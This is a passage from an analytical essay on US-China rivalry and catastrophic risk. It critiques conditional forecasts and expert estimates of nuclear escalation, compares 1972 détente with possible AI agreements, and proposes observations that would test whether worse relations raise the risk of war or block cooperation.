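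Those answers can't all be right, because the overall chance of war has to lie between the chances in the two cases, and 15% doesn't lie between 4.9% and 5%. The 22 people were probably more optimistic than the 575, or had stopped updating their forecasts. Another conditional question by will_aldred, about American sea-launched cruise missiles, gave 10% and 4%, but had only six forecasters. When its condition came true, Metaculus cancelled the other half of the question. Only one half of any conditional forecast can be tested, so nobody can check the predicted difference between the two cases.

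McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, tried to include lost cooperation as well as war. McGuire, an amateur forecaster with a good record on Metaculus, estimated that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance that a disaster kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. He reached that figure by adding two products:

- **Nuclear war:** a 37% chance of invasion, times a 50% chance that the United States fights, times a 5% chance that the war turns nuclear, gives 0.9%.
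- **Lost cooperation:** he put the risk from AI and engineered diseases at 10%. He assumed that 40% of this was avoidable, that 75% of the avoidable part needed international cooperation, that 65% of that needed the United States and China, and that an invasion would cut the prospects for cooperation by a third. This gives 0.6%.

But the nuclear figure already accounts for the 37% chance of an invasion, while the cooperation figure assumes an invasion happens. The total is about 3.1 points if both assume an invasion, and about 1.2 if both account for the 37% chance. McGuire openly made up the inputs for cooperation, so the correction matters less than the method, which at least shows which numbers need defending.

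Experts' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation can differ widely. For the Carnegie Endowment study *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), researchers held three workshops with 36 experts, including one workshop on the United States and China. Each scenario began with a crisis in 2029 that had killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance of each further step, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one of the China scenarios, their estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

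Modest disagreements about the probability of each step can produce huge disagreements about the combined probability. Five steps with a 10% chance each give 1 in 100,000, while five with a 1% chance each give 1 in 10 billion. Clare's chains of probabilities have the same weakness. The Carnegie researchers tried to compare the danger of different kinds of crisis, but experts' estimates varied so much that no comparison was close to statistically significant. If these estimates can't show whether a crisis with China is more dangerous than one with North Korea, they are unlikely to show the effect of somewhat worse relations.

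Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well. Yet the two groups' estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 differ by a factor of five. Forecasters who are accurate about the next three years may also not be good at predicting a rare disaster decades away.

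A better survey could describe the world in 2035 to two groups of forecasters, with the same AI systems and weapons but calm US-China relations for one group and hostile relations for the other. This would stop forecasters from treating hostility as a sign of something else, such as faster progress in AI. The survey would still measure opinions, but they would be about whether rivalry itself raises the risk.

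### Why 1972 is an imperfect guide

Even if everyone agreed on what détente did in the 1970s, a new détente might work differently.

When Nixon and Brezhnev agreed in 1972 to stop building missile silos, their governments owned the missiles, so they could order their own armed forces to stop. Private companies build today's leading AI systems, so a president who promised to limit them would need laws or licences to make American companies comply. Beijing has more power over Chinese companies, but it would still have to monitor many of them.

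Missile silos were also easy to count from space. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours and hide on a few drives, so limits on software would require much more trust, or much better ways of checking, than limits on silos did.

In 1972, trade between the US and China was worth less than $100 million. Now the two economies depend on each other enough that each country can badly hurt the other. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group describes the current calm as a "tactical truce" that came after both governments saw how much economic pain the other could cause. This dependence gives them a reason for restraint that Nixon and Mao didn't have, but it also gives them more to fight over. Each also has an incentive to become less dependent, and if that happens, the restraint might disappear.

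The biggest difference from Nixon's opening to China may be the lack of a common enemy. Fear of the Soviet Union brought Washington and Beijing together and made a stronger China useful to the United States. Russia is now China's partner. Danger from AI could partly take the Soviet Union's place, as the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model suggests, but the two governments are also competing over AI.

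So the 1970s probably make détente look easier than it would be now, but they may also make it look less useful. The treaties of that decade did little to slow the arms race, while an AI agreement made before either country had superintelligence might prevent something that a later agreement couldn't undo.

### What would change the assessment

Small, frequent events can be much better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose that under one theory the Chinese military answers 80% of American crisis calls whatever the state of relations, and under another it answers only 40% when relations are bad. If it answered four out of ten calls during a bad year, that result would be about 46 times as likely under the second theory as under the first. In the earlier example, evidence that strong would take more than 700 years of peace. The calls would test only whether hostility disrupts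 communication, though, and separate evidence would be needed to show that unanswered calls make war more likely.

Similar observations could test each premise:

| Premise | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worse relations make war more likely | Dangerous encounters rise after quarrels over trade or technology, with no change in Taiwan's politics or the military balance | A serious Taiwan crisis breaks out while relations are good, or the two sides quickly contain one while relations are bad |
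| Worse relations make technology more dangerous | AI companies shorten safety tests, or officials drop planned rules, soon after relations worsen, and their private records name China as the reason | Testing times follow competition between American companies and don't change with relations |
| Worse relations block useful cooperation | A government withholds virus samples or an AI warning because of an unrelated dispute, and the delay does harm | The AI incident channel carries a real warning during a dispute, and the other side believes it and acts |

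Private records matter for the second premise because companies and officials have reasons to blame China in public even when they are acting for other reasons. Historians learned what Kissinger had really told Israel in 1973 only when the documents were released thirty years later, and AI companies have no duty to release their records.

The premise that hostility hinders cooperation may be tested sooner. If Trump and Xi let the tariff truce lapse and tariffs rise again, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue and the talks on military communication, as it suspended military and climate talks in August 2022. If officials instead keep meeting and answering each other's calls during a new trade war, hostility may be less of an obstacle to cooperation than it seemed in 2022.
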